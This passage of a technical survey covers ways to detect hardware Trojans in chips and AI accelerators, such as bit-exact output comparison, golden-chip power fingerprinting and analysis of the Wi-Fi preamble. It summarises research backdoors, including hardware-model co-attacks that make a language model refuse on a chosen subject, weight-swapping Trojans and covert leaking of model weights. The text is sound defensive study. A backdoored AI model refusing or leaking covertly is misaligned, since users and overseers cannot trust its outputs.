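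*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) generates programs that a buyer can use to test a processor without its netlist. It starts from an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set and finds events that rarely occur in ordinary programs, such as a misaligned memory access. A large language model writes a short program to cause each event. If the program fails, the model gets the error report and tries again. The buyer then runs the finished programs on the processor under test.

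On two other open-source processors, the programs caused 83% and 85% of the rarest events. For triggers that need several events, coverage on the first processor ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the processor. Hasan and colleagues measured this in simulation, where they could watch the internal signals. The buyer of a real chip sees only the programs' output, and would notice a Trojan only if it changed that output. The method also needs a comparable open design to learn from, and a buyer may not find one for a proprietary AI accelerator.

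### Triggers that patterns don't reach

The usual form of the test needs a clean netlist, because simulating an infected one will predict the infected chip's responses. A netlist can also look clean when the chip is infected. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* describes Trojans inside a standard cell, one of the ready-made gates from which software assembles a chip. The netlist still lists the original cell, so the pattern generator has no record of the rare condition inside the altered cell.

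Attackers can also build triggers from signals that aren't rare. On three small circuits, Dupuis and colleagues built triggers from pairs of signals that readily take both values. About 2.5% of these triggers never fired in a million random patterns, although some input would fire each one. The generators described above start from a list of rare signals, so they wouldn't target these triggers.

Sequential triggers are harder still because the tester has to produce several events, sometimes in the right order. Chakraborty and colleagues tested MERO on small counters that advance whenever two rare signals coincide. On three circuits, it fired 99% of the triggers without a counter and 93% of those with 32 counter states. But an attacker can use a much longer counter and leave its registers out of the scan chains, so that the tester can't set them directly. *Bomberman* describes "ticking timebomb"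 triggers, which move closer to firing the longer the system runs. A 48-bit counter that advances a billion times per second takes more than three days to count through all its values, but a factory test lasts minutes. Dupuis and colleagues note that large sequential triggers take up more hardware, which makes them easier to find by measuring power.

A2, the capacitor trigger that Jain and colleagues describe, depends on how rapidly a wire switches. The generators choose signal values for a single moment, so they don't target the switching rate. Jain and colleagues conclude that pattern-based tests can detect neither sequential nor analogue Trojans, which is too strong for sequential Trojans that use small counters but reasonable for A2.

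Test patterns that fail to activate a trigger may still help a tester who is measuring power, because they can cause part of the Trojan's circuitry to switch and draw more current.

### Checking the preamble bit for bit

Searching for rare signals won't detect the always-on Trojan that leaks AI model weights over Wi-Fi. But that Trojan changes the preamble, so a tester could catch it by reading the baseband's digital samples before they reach the digital-to-analogue converter and comparing them with the correct values.

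Radio noise and analogue variation haven't yet affected the signal when it leaves the baseband. The baseband calculates with whole numbers, and with the same settings a clean one should produce exactly the same preamble in every frame. Suppose the converter takes 12-bit samples, which run from −2,048 to 2,047, and the preamble's root-mean-square amplitude is 512. The 12 subcarriers are equally strong, so each has an amplitude of 512/√12, or about 148. Weakening one by 15% moves every I/Q sample by about 22 steps, and an exact comparison can detect a difference of one step.

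A designer can compare the samples with a simulation of the clean baseband. If the designer knows the bits and settings that went into the frame, the simulation can predict the header and frame data as well as the preamble. The Wi-Fi standard alone is a less exact reference because it fixes the ideal preamble values but leaves rounding, scaling and filtering to the designer, so a clean chip's samples will differ slightly from the ideal ones. A tester who has only the standard could convert the samples back into subcarriers and look for any that are about 15% too weak.

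The tester can also do this without a netlist, by comparing the chip with itself. The tester records the preamble, loads different weights into the accelerator's memory, and records the preamble again. The weights should not affect the preamble, so any difference is suspicious. The chip's transmit power, channel and calibration must stay the same throughout, because many radios adjust their digital samples for them. The tester should also try many sets of weights and record many frames, since some leaked bytes might not weaken any subcarrier.

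The recording should take place while the chip runs a model normally. Scan tests often disconnect memories from the surrounding logic, which could cut the Trojan off from the weights it leaks. A Trojan with a trigger could also detect test mode and stay inactive.

Access to the samples is the main obstacle. A designer can stop the clock during the preamble and use the scan chains to read the registers that feed the converter, repeating this for each of the 160 samples in the preamble's first part. A built-in memory that records samples at full speed would be much more convenient, if the designer included one. The buyer of a single-chip device usually can't use either method, because the manufacturer has closed the test interface.

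If the baseband and the analogue front end are separate chips, the samples may cross the circuit board in digital form, and an outside laboratory can record them there. The boards that Barbaza and colleagues used are built this way. A government inspector could require a manufacturer to open the test interface, but that interface is part of the suspect chip. The interface has to read the wires that feed the converter, because a Trojan could alter the samples anywhere between the recording point and the converter.

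A Trojan in the analogue front end would pass even a perfect version of this check, because it changes the wave only after the converter. It still needs a connection that carries the weights to it, but that connection is missing from the clean netlist and need not feed any register that the tester can read. Some radios can route their transmitted signal back into their own receiver, which would let a tester record the signal after it has passed through part of the front end. The recorded signal would contain noise and the effects of small imperfections in the analogue circuits, so even a clean chip would not match the reference bit for bit.

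## Comparing an AI accelerator's outputs with a software copy of the model

A buyer who supplied the AI model can work out what the chip should output, even without the netlist needed to work out what every register should contain. The buyer runs the same inputs through the chip and through a software copy of the model on a trusted computer, then investigates every difference. The software should be bit-accurate, meaning that it reproduces the chip's number formats and rounding exactly.

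An image classifier calculates one score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A Trojan can change the scores without changing which class scores highest, so the tester should compare all the scores if the chip outputs them.

### Why a clean chip may disagree with the software

Developers usually train neural networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. This rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, the 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. If a chip starts with 16,777,216 and adds 1 twice, each addition rounds back down to 16,777,216. If it adds the two 1s first, the total is 16,777,218. Accelerators split long sums among many arithmetic units, and different chips split them differently.

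Rounding differences between processors can change a model's answer. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered models so that a chosen input lay very close to the boundary between two classes. Rounding on selected graphics processors then moved the input across that boundary. The processors had no Trojan, so a mismatch can also come from a tampered model.

A tester can remove the rounding differences by making the software perform operations in exactly the same order as the chip, if the manufacturer discloses that order. Otherwise the tester has to allow a small tolerance, and the comparison will miss a Trojan whose changes to the outputs stay within it.

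Many accelerators for small devices use 8-bit integers, which make the comparison much easier because integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the register. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 131,000 products without overflowing. The chip then scales the total back to 8 bits, and the software has to use the same rounding rule. If the chip rounds 2.5 up to 3 and the software rounds it to the nearest even number, 2, their results will differ. Once the rules are the same, a clean chip's output should match the software's on every bit. Even one mismatch is then worth investigating, though the cause may be an ordinary defect.

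### A Trojan that swaps weights as they load

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) added a Trojan to a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran the modified design on an FPGA. The accelerator can't hold a whole network, so it loads the weights in portions from shared memory. The Trojan compares each memory address with a stored list and substitutes the attacker's weights when an address matches.

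The list is empty when the chip leaves the factory. The attacker later extracts the model from a device in the field, works out which weights to change, and loads the replacements. The team loaded them by reconfiguring the FPGA. A manufactured chip would need a hidden programming interface, which the team did not build.

Replacing 30 weights in the last layer of a traffic-sign classifier made the accelerator read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign 78.15% of the time when the stop sign carried a patch covering 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, and the accelerator ran at its normal speed. Quantisation alone had lowered the clean model's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, so even a clean chip would give different answers from the original model on at least 2.9% of the images. A tester therefore has to compare the chip with the quantised model.

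A buyer who tests a new device will find nothing, because the Trojan has no weights to substitute yet. Once the attacker has loaded them, the Trojan substitutes them every time the model runs, with or without the patch. Each class score is a sum of weights multiplied by activations, the outputs of the neurons in the layer before. Changing the weights by Δ*w*ᵢ therefore shifts the score by

Δ*s* = Σ Δ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

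where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*. The shift is zero only if those neurons are inactive or the changes cancel out, although rounding can hide a small shift. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the chip's outputs with the quantised software model, but they didn't try it. If the tester compares scores and not just answers, a few ordinary images may be enough.

### Trojans split between model and chip

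In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split the attack between the model and the accelerator. They edited image classifiers so that one to three neurons activate unusually strongly when an image contains a 3 × 3 pixel patch. A trigger circuit checks a few bits of those activations, and the payload then raises the score of the attacker's chosen class above all the others. On a clean chip, the edited models still classified nearly all patched images correctly. On an infected chip, the one-neuron versions assigned patched images to the attacker's class every time, and the three-neuron versions did so 93% to 100% of the time.

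The result of the comparison depends on which copy of the model the buyer has. If the buyer downloaded a model that someone had already edited, the chip and the software will disagree only on images that activate the trigger. If the buyer trained the model and the chip's supplier edited it, comparing the chip with the original on ordinary images should be enough. The edits lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, by up to 2.8 percentage points. With the largest drop, at least 28 in every 1,000 test images got a different answer. One version lost no accuracy on handwritten digits, so there the tester might have to compare the models' output scores as well as their answers. The buyer should also quantise the model or be able to repeat the supplier's quantisation, because otherwise the supplier can blame quantisation for any differences.

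*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to language models. The trigger compares up to eight pairs of the model's internal values and fires when every comparison gives a specific result. Each comparison gives either result about half the time, so a pattern generator that searches for rare signals finds none to target. In a simulation with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, the payload never activated.

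In one version, the trigger fires when the model mentions a chosen subject, and the model then refuses to answer. The prompt doesn't need to contain anything unusual. The trigger also requires a signal that the chip is writing text and not reading a prompt, so feeding the chip finished text won't set it off. The tester has to let the chip write an answer, then run that answer through the software copy and compare the two sets of scores for each word.

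The language-model Trojan also affected answers to prompts without the attacker's trigger word. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, refused 1.7% of these prompts on clean hardware and 5.1% on infected hardware. If the Trojan caused the whole increase, a comparison on 100 such prompts would have about a 97% chance of including at least one changed answer. The team tested the attack against published backdoor detectors but not against comparison with a software copy of the model.

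### A Trojan that counts inputs

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) targets FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a quantised network into an accelerator design for an FPGA. An attacker who controls part of the compiler can add a counter and a small payload to the network's last layer. The payload changes the class scores on every fifth input, or on the fifth and all later ones. FINN's built-in check compares the design's output with a reference, but each run uses one input and resets the design, so the counter never reaches five.

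The most damaging version reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the same as random guessing. The mildest lowered accuracy on a set of small photographs by only 0.9 percentage points.

Running five inputs without a reset would activate this Trojan, but an attacker can choose a much larger count. The digit accelerator processes 737,655 images per second, so it would take 1.6 hours to run through a 32-bit counter and 17 days to run through a 40-bit one. The photograph accelerator processes 1,995 images per second, so it would take 25 days for the 32-bit counter and 17 years for the 40-bit one. Any input advances the counter, so the tester can reuse the same images, and the software has to calculate the correct answers only once.

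### A Trojan in a single spiking neuron

Neurons in a spiking neural network communicate through brief pulses called spikes, whose timing carries the information. In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025) designed a Trojan that monitors one neuron for a particular series of spikes. When the series appears, the payload makes that neuron fire constantly from then on.

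In a simulated gesture recogniser, the series was ten time steps long, with a spike on every other step. The team calculated a 15-millisecond input that produces this series, and none of the 1,341 recordings in the gesture collection produced it by accident. They also built the Trojan into an FPGA accelerator that recognises the four suits of playing cards. Once active, the Trojan reduced accuracy from 85% to 25% because it made the accelerator output "hearts" every time.

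A tester could try to calculate an activating input for every neuron and every possible series. Raptis and colleagues estimate that a network with 1,790 neurons would need about 18.3 million inputs for a ten-step series. Calculating the single input for the gesture recogniser took about two minutes, so at that speed the full set would take about 70 years on one machine. Raptis and colleagues suggest concentrating on neurons whose failure changes the network's answers. But 1,598 of the 1,790 neurons changed at least one answer when they fired constantly, so the tester would have to rank them by how much damage their failure does.

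The Trojans add little to their host designs. The table gives the largest increases each paper reports. None of the figures comes from a manufactured chip containing the Trojan.

| Trojan | Extra logic | Change in power |
|---|---|---|
| Evil from Within | 0.24% | Not reported |
| HAMLOCK, image classifiers | 0.10% of chip area | 3.39% on the smallest design, at most 0.05% on the others |
| HAMLOCK's language-model successor | 4 logic blocks added to 232,998 | 0.07% |
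| FINN-Tro | 6.71% for digits, 2.50% for photographs | Under 1% |
| Spiking-network Trojan | 0.14% | 0.03% |

### Why scans of the model find nothing

Researchers have built many tools to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input pattern triggers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small patch that makes a model misclassify images, and MNTD looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. Both examine the model, on the assumption that the hardware will run it faithfully.

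With the weight-swapping Trojan, the stored model is bit-for-bit identical to the owner's original, so a scan finds nothing and a cryptographic check of the file passes. HAMLOCK does edit the stored model, but no patch makes the edited model misclassify an image on clean hardware. Neural Cleanse and MNTD detected none of the edited models.

Some tools can test the finished device, where the Trojan is active, but they look for suspicious behaviour without a correct answer to compare against. Two of them, STRIP and BBCal, generally did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK on infected hardware. Another, BEAT, looks for prompts that make a language model comply with harmful requests. It caught 93% to 97% of them at its usual setting when the Trojan acted from the first word, but at most 12% when the Trojan acted only after the model had begun with an ordinary refusal. Comparing the output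 with a software copy's would reveal the change in either case, if the tester used a prompt that triggered the Trojan and compared enough of the answer.

### What a million matching answers prove

If a chip gives a wrong answer on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen inputs all match the software is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A million matches therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the chip is wrong on at most about 3 in a million inputs. At that rate, a camera that classifies 30 frames per second could make about eight errors a day.

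The calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the chip will receive in use, and that the chip behaves the same way throughout. The second assumption is false if a counter triggers the Trojan or if an attacker programs the Trojan after the test.

Comparing the chip's outputs with the software copy's on ordinary photographs can miss a Trojan if an attacker chooses the input that triggers it. A colour patch of 3 × 3 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, has 2²¹⁶ possible versions, or about 10⁶⁵. A trigger may respond to many similar patches, but ordinary photographs could still easily contain none of them. The chip would then make no errors on ordinary photographs, as the test suggests, but would still give wrong outputs for any image the attacker had prepared.

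### Making the comparison harder to evade

The owner can rearrange the neurons within a layer without changing what the network calculates, as long as they rearrange the next layer's weights to match. With integer arithmetic, the results stay identical. Warnecke and colleagues suggest rearranging the weights so that their Trojan can't find the ones it targets, which they say would disable the Trojan but not detect it. However, the version they built identifies weights by memory address, so it would presumably overwrite whatever weights are now at those addresses. This could cause more mismatches and make the Trojan easier to detect. Rearranging neurons could also disrupt HAMLOCK, whose trigger monitors particular neurons, but it wouldn't stop a Trojan that only counts inputs.

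Running two vendors' chips side by side checks every input the device receives, including the attacker's. If only one chip contains the Trojan, their outputs will differ when the Trojan changes an answer. The chips must not share a bought-in accelerator block, and they should compute in integers, since rounding differences would otherwise cause false alarms. The owner can settle a disagreement by running the stored input through the software copy of the model. A second chip adds expense and uses more power, so this method is easier to justify in a car than in a cheap sensor.

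To run the software copy less often, the owner can save a random sample of inputs and answers while the device is in use and check them later. If the owner checks a fraction *r* of inputs and the attacker uses the Trojan *k* times, the chance of catching at least one use is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. Checking 1% of inputs gives a 95% chance after about 300 uses but only a 1% chance after a single use. Sampling therefore works best against Trojans with lasting effects, such as the one that makes a spiking neuron fire constantly. Something other than the suspect chip should choose and store the sample, so that the Trojan can't behave differently on the inputs the owner will check.

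### When the Trojan only copies the weights

The always-on Trojan that leaks weights over Wi-Fi does not change the accelerator's calculations, so a chip containing it should pass all these comparisons, however many inputs the tester runs.

The test could even help the attacker steal the model. Barbaza and colleagues leaked one byte per Wi-Fi frame. At that rate, if the device reports each result in a separate frame, a million results will leak a million bytes, enough for 16 copies of their quantised digit-reading model. The tester should therefore collect the results by cable with the radio off, or work in a room that blocks radio signals.

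## Measuring power and emissions against trusted chips

A Trojan that reads a weight from memory and carries it to a radio uses a little energy, even when all the accelerator's results are correct. Its circuitry also gives off heat and a faint electromagnetic field, and it can slow the signals it touches. Side-channel fingerprinting looks for these effects. The tester measures trusted ("golden") chips, works out how much they differ from one another, and flags any new chip that falls outside that range. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) introduced the method, borrowing it from attackers who extract encryption keys by measuring a chip's power draw.

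### From traces to a threshold

The tester first chooses a workload, such as one neural network, and gives every chip the same inputs because the current depends on the data. Supply voltage, temperature and clock speed also have to match, and the tester should switch off automatic power management. An AI accelerator's fixed schedule helps recordings from different chips line up well.

A small resistor in the supply line lets an oscilloscope record the current. A probe just above the package picks up the electromagnetic field without touching the chip. To measure delay, the tester can raise the clock speed until a signal arrives too late. Many chips already have temperature sensors. Each method produces a trace, a long list of numbers, and the tester averages many traces from the same chip to reduce noise.

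Let *x*ₖ be the average trace of golden chip *k*, written as a vector. With *n* golden chips, the mean trace and the covariance matrix are

*μ* = (1/*n*) Σₖ *x*ₖ

*C* = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *μ*)(*x*ₖ − *μ*)ᵀ

Many samples in a trace rise and fall together, so the tester can describe a trace of 10,000 samples with far fewer numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on along which the golden chips differ most. These are the eigenvectors of *C*, and each eigenvalue *λ*ᵢ is the variance along its direction. A new chip with trace *x* has the coordinates

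*y*ᵢ = *v*ᵢᵀ(*x* − *μ*)

The tester keeps *d* of these coordinates and calculates the chip's distance from the trusted population:

*D*² = Σᵢ *y*ᵢ²/*λ*ᵢ

Dividing by *λ*ᵢ gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean chips vary little. If clean chips follow a normal distribution and the tester has measured enough of them, *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. With three coordinates, a threshold of 7.81 falsely flags 5% of clean chips.

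Keeping only the directions with the largest variance can be a mistake, because those mostly describe process variation, and the Trojan may show up in a direction the tester has discarded. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, describes how Agrawal and colleagues instead projected the traces onto a subspace in which infected and clean chips differ. The tester also needs enough golden chips, because ten chips can reveal variation in at most nine directions, and how much clean chips vary in any other direction remains unknown.

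### The first fingerprints

Agrawal and colleagues proposed measuring a few chips from a batch, then taking those chips apart to confirm that they had no Trojans. The tester would check the remaining chips statistically, without damaging them.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated power traces. According to Jin and Makris's *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), the circuits performed RSA encryption, and the Trojans ranged from 1.4% down to 0.01% of the circuit's size. Agrawal and colleagues reported detecting Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit, but expected that finding even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design. Mukherjee and colleagues judge the method not very effective against small Trojans when the simulation includes process variation.

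The procedure is most useful if the foundry infects only part of a batch. If every chip contains the Trojan, the tester should find it in the chips taken apart for inspection, without measuring power. To infect only some chips, the foundry needs a second version of at least one mask, which adds cost. If the Trojan came with a third-party design block, the tester will wrongly accept the inspected chips as golden, and the rest of the batch will match them.

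Jin and Makris measured delay instead of power. A small Trojan draws a tiny share of a whole chip's power, but a signal passes through only a limited number of gates between two registers, so one extra gate can noticeably change its delay. They simulated a DES encryption circuit equivalent to 3,147 simple gates and applied 163 test patterns. Measuring the delay at each of 64 outputs for each pattern gave 10,432 measurements per chip.

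They split these into 64 groups, one per output, and used principal component analysis to reduce each group to three coordinates. For each group, they then drew a convex hull around the clean chips' points, the smallest convex surface that contains them all. A chip passed only if its points lay inside or near all 64 surfaces.

The experiment had 990 clean chips and 800 infected ones, with gate delays varying by up to 7.5% either way. Three of the four Trojans were comparators that took up 0.13% of the circuit, and the test detected every chip that contained one. The fourth was a larger counter that took up 0.76%, and the test detected only 36% of those chips. The comparators put an extra gate in the signal's path, while the counter only added electrical load, which slowed the signal slightly.

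Jin and Makris give no false-alarm rate, which weakens the 100% figure. They used all 990 clean chips to draw the surfaces, so none could fall outside. With 64 surfaces, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% on each would add up to about 6% per chip if the errors were independent. The simulation also used a single altered gate library for each chip, so gates of the same type on one chip had the same timing parameters, which would differ on a real chip.

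### Why more traces don't help

Suppose a Trojan adds 0.1% to a chip's power draw, while power draw varies among clean chips with a standard deviation of 5%. The Trojan's effect is then 0.02 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 5% of clean chips would flag about 5.2% of infected ones, which is hardly better than picking chips at random.

Averaging traces reduces only the measurement noise. If the variation between chips has standard deviation *σ*ₚ and the noise in one trace has standard deviation *σ*ₘ, the average of *R* traces varies between chips by

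√(*σ*ₚ² + *σ*ₘ²/*R*)

If measurement noise and manufacturing variation between chips are both 5%, a single trace per chip gives a spread of about 7.1%. Averaging 10,000 traces per chip reduces the noise to 0.05%, but the spread is still 5% because the chips themselves differ.

A tester who ignores ordinary process variation can get a very convincing false alarm. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a method that compares electromagnetic measurements from a golden chip and a suspect one using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated error. If two clean chips differ by 5%, with 5% noise per trace, then after 10,000 traces from each, the difference is about 71 times its estimated error. The test correctly shows that the chips differ, but process variation caused the difference.

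Measuring more chips does help, if the tester wants to know whether a whole lot is infected. The difference between the averages of two lots of *n* chips has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/*n*). For a Trojan with effect *δ* and error rates of 5% each way, the tester needs

*n* = 2 × (3.29 × *σ*/*δ*)²

where 3.29 is twice the 1.645 from the one-sided 5% threshold. With *δ* = 0.1% and *σ* = 5%, that comes to about 54,000 chips per lot. Even this assumes that clean lots have exactly the same average. In practice, temperature and pressure in the factory vary from wafer to wafer, and an average shift of 0.1% between two clean lots would be unremarkable.

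The other way to improve the odds is to compare the power of individual regions instead of whole chips. If the tester splits the same chip into ten equal regions and runs a workload that uses only one at a time, a Trojan in one region now adds 1% to that region's power. Dividing the region's power by a neighbour's removes any variation that affects both equally. The table shows what this could achieve, assuming the tester knows which region to check and accepts false alarms on 5% of clean chips.

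| Comparison | Trojan's effect | Variation between clean chips | Infected chips caught | Chips needed per lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 0.1% | 5% | 5.2% | About 54,000 |
| One region | 1% | 5% | 7.4% | About 540 |
| Ratio of two regions | 1% | 2% | 13% | 87 |
| Ratio of two regions | 1% | 0.5% | 64% | 6 |

The 2% and 0.5% figures are illustrative guesses. The ratio's actual variation depends on the chip, so the tester has to measure it on golden chips.

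### Comparing regions of one chip

Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, turned this into a complete test. They measure the current *I*ᵢ of each region while the others are as quiet as possible, then calculate a relative difference for every pair:

*S*ᵢⱼ = (*I*ᵢ − *I*ⱼ)/*I*ᵢ

A chip's score is the sum of the squared differences between its values and those of a typical golden chip:

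*D* = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*S*ᵢⱼ(chip) − *S*ᵢⱼ(golden))²

The threshold is the score of a golden chip with unusually large process variation. Despite the method's name, the tester still needs golden chips or a good simulation to know which differences are normal.

A gate's switching current depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which its transistors turn on. Du and colleagues explain that if the threshold voltage is higher than usual across the whole chip, every region's current falls by about the same proportion, so the variation cancels and *S*ᵢⱼ stays the same. Random differences between gates average out when many gates switch together, and 50 were enough in their simulations. Gradual changes from one side of the chip to the other don't cancel as well, so neighbouring regions make the best pairs.

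The test was simulated on 500 clean and 500 infected copies of a 32-bit arithmetic unit, with a Trojan that took up less than 0.01% of the unit's area. Threshold voltages varied by up to 20% either way. The test detected 94.1% of infected chips and raised false alarms on 0.9% of clean ones. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of chips out of 500, so they probably come from a fitted curve or additional simulations. For a digital filter, the test detected 93.4% of infected chips, with 2.28% false alarms.

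In a much smaller physical experiment, Du and colleagues loaded a processor onto ten FPGAs from one lot. They added a Trojan to two of them, taking up 0.08% of the area. They measured the current at eight supply pins and found both infected chips. They then repeated the comparison within the arithmetic unit and traced the Trojan to the part that does subtraction.

The test caught both infected chips, which is encouraging, but a test that catches only 22% of infected chips would catch both 5% of the time. The threshold was also based partly on the two clean chips in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag a new clean chip.

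The method works best when testers can switch on regions of the chip separately. AI accelerators have an advantage because their arrays contain many copies of the same arithmetic unit. In principle, testers can have every copy multiply the same numbers and compare each copy's measurements with the others'. The memory controller and the radio have no identical copies, so testers cannot check them for Trojans this way.

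### Making a quiet Trojan show itself

A Trojan draws little current while it waits for its trigger, because a gate uses most of its power when its output changes. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that power measurements clearly reveal a Trojan when it activates, but that triggering it with random inputs is impractical.

The tester may need to activate only part of a Trojan's trigger. Suppose a trigger combines eight independent signals, each of which takes its rare value in 10% of patterns. All eight take their rare values together about once in 100 million patterns. But if the attacker built the trigger from two-input AND gates, each gate in the first layer outputs 1 about once in 100 patterns. The gate draws a small pulse of current whenever its output changes.

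MERS (multiple excitation of rare switching) is a pattern generator adapted from MERO, which drives each rare signal to its rare value many times. Holding a signal at its rare value does little for a power measurement, because the signal has to change to make the gates after it switch. MERS therefore looks for pairs of consecutive patterns that make each rare signal switch to its rare value at least *N* times. It then reorders the patterns so that the rest of the chip switches less. Both steps increase the Trojan's share of the total current.

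Other generators focus on where activity occurs. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a two-stage method that divides a chip into regions, then searches for patterns that keep one region busy and the others quiet. This fits well with self-referencing. Du and colleagues similarly use MERO to choose patterns likely to cause activity in a Trojan within each region.

Some measurements need no switching, because transistors leak a little current even when idle and a dormant Trojan adds to the chip's total leakage. In one experiment that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, the researchers measured this leakage at several supply points, using 30 golden chips to set the limits and 12 others as controls. Separate controls give a fairer estimate of false alarms than reusing the golden chips.

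The Waterloo thesis also tested ring oscillators, loops of gates whose switching speed depends on the local supply voltage. A network of them can detect the extra load from a Trojan. On a 28-nanometre process, the network classified every clean and infected device correctly, although the experiment used only one benchmark Trojan. A chip's designer would have to include the oscillators before fabrication, and a dishonest foundry would see them in the layout.

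Many power measurements can detect a Trojan only after it activates, but backscattering, another side-channel technique, can find dormant ones. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) states that even recent machine-learning methods can detect Trojans only after activation, which is too strong as a rule for side channels in general.

In backscattering, the tester aims a steady radio-frequency signal at the chip and records the reflection. As transistors switch, they change the chip's electrical impedance, which adds frequencies to the reflection on either side of the original one. The reflection carries information about the state of the circuits as well as the current they draw. A Trojan's extra gates can alter the reflection even while its payload is inactive. The tester can also choose a signal frequency that avoids interference and focus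 the signal on part of the chip.

Mukherjee and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers recorded a clean design on one FPGA board, then tested nine other boards of the same type. The method detected three different dormant Trojans and raised no false alarms. This is better evidence than tests on the training board, because the other nine had their own process variation. However, with only nine clean boards, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. The experiment is also easier on an FPGA because researchers can load clean and infected designs onto the same piece of silicon, whereas in manufactured chips the two circuits are always on different pieces.

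### Traces from one chip or from many

Machine learning can replace the manually set threshold. In *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, Sarker and Dofe trained a neural network to compress and rebuild power traces from a clean encryption circuit on an FPGA. The network rebuilds unfamiliar traces poorly, so a large error suggests a Trojan. Across 20,000 clean and 20,000 infected traces, the infected ones produced significantly larger errors. The Trojan was a ring oscillator switched on by an internal signal, and ring oscillators are fairly noisy circuits.

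In these experiments, the number of chips matters much more than the number of traces. If the training and test traces all come from one board, they don't include process variation between chips. Given enough traces, the network could then detect a 0.1% change in power almost perfectly and still fail on the next board. A useful experiment trains the network on some chips and tests it on others, with clean chips in both groups. The test set should also include Trojans that were not used in training, because the real attacker's design won't have been.

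### Looking for the weight reads

The always-on Trojan that leaks AI model weights over Wi-Fi is active without special input patterns, so testers don't have to find any. But at full speed it reads only about 3,100 bytes per second from the weight memory. An accelerator that makes a billion reads per second reads memory more than 300,000 times as often. Even if memory reads accounted for all the chip's power, the Trojan would increase that power by only about 0.0003%. With 5% variation between chips, testers would need more than 5 billion chips per lot, according to the formula above.

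The tester can choose a better workload, in which the radio transmits continuously while the accelerator sits idle with a model in its memory. A clean chip should then read the weights rarely, if at all. An electromagnetic probe above the memory could record a short window around the start of each frame. In an hour the device would send about 11 million full-sized frames, and averaging the recordings would reduce random noise by a factor of about 3,300. Process variation can't create a pulse when nothing is reading the memory, although it can change the size of the pulse from a read.

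Du and colleagues rely on the same principle when they quieten every region except one. However, the transmitter interferes strongly, and it starts up just as the tester is recording. Some chips also keep radio data and weights in the same memory, so clean chips of this kind would show reads too. The Trojan could also fetch several bytes at once and store them, which would leave no pulse before most frames. Barbaza and colleagues didn't try any version of this test, so their work doesn't show whether the pulse would be visible.

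In 2025, Das, Hasler and colleagues manufactured a 22-nanometre chip, rather than using an FPGA, with a Trojan that leaks the key from an encryption accelerator. They say the Trojan's area and power are too small to detect. That may well be true when measuring the power of the whole chip, but it's unclear whether comparing regions of the chip would reveal the Trojan.

### Looking for the altered preamble block

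The change to the preamble block is probably a better target than the memory reads. In the FPGA version, the baseband's logic grew by roughly 1%. Suppose the extra logic switches as much as the rest of the baseband, but only during the altered part of the preamble. That part lasts 8 of the 322 microseconds in a full frame cycle, so the Trojan would add about 0.025% to the baseband's average power.

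A tester who records only those 8 microseconds would see the full 1%. With 5% variation between chips, that is still only 0.2 standard deviations, so the tester would need about 540 chips per lot.

The tester can use the second part of the preamble as a reference, because the Trojan doesn't alter it and much of the same circuitry produces it a few microseconds later. The tester can divide the power during the first part by the power during the second and compare the ratio with that of golden chips. If the ratio varies by 0.5% between clean chips, the test would catch 64% of infected ones with 5% false alarms. If it varies by 0.2%, the test would catch more than 99.9%. Both figures depend on the assumed 1%, and the extra logic could easily switch less than that.

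This works only if the baseband has its own supply pin or the tester places an electromagnetic probe directly over it. On a shared supply, the power drawn by the radio's power amplifier would mask the baseband's. The weakened preamble carries less power, so the amplifier's draw might change too, but a tester can measure the drop in power more directly in the transmitted signal.

Delay measurement might also detect the Trojan. Its connection to the weight memory only adds load to existing wires, like the counter that Jin and Makris mostly missed. The altered preamble block is more like their comparators, because it probably puts extra logic between the stored preamble values and the converter. The tester would have to measure the paths through that block, and a foundry that knew this could speed up the surrounding gates to compensate.

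A designer with scan access can check the preamble samples bit for bit, so these measurements are more useful to an outside laboratory that has golden chips but can't access the test interface. Buyers rarely have golden chips, so some researchers work on methods that don't need them, including Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*.

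## Measuring power and emissions without a trusted chip

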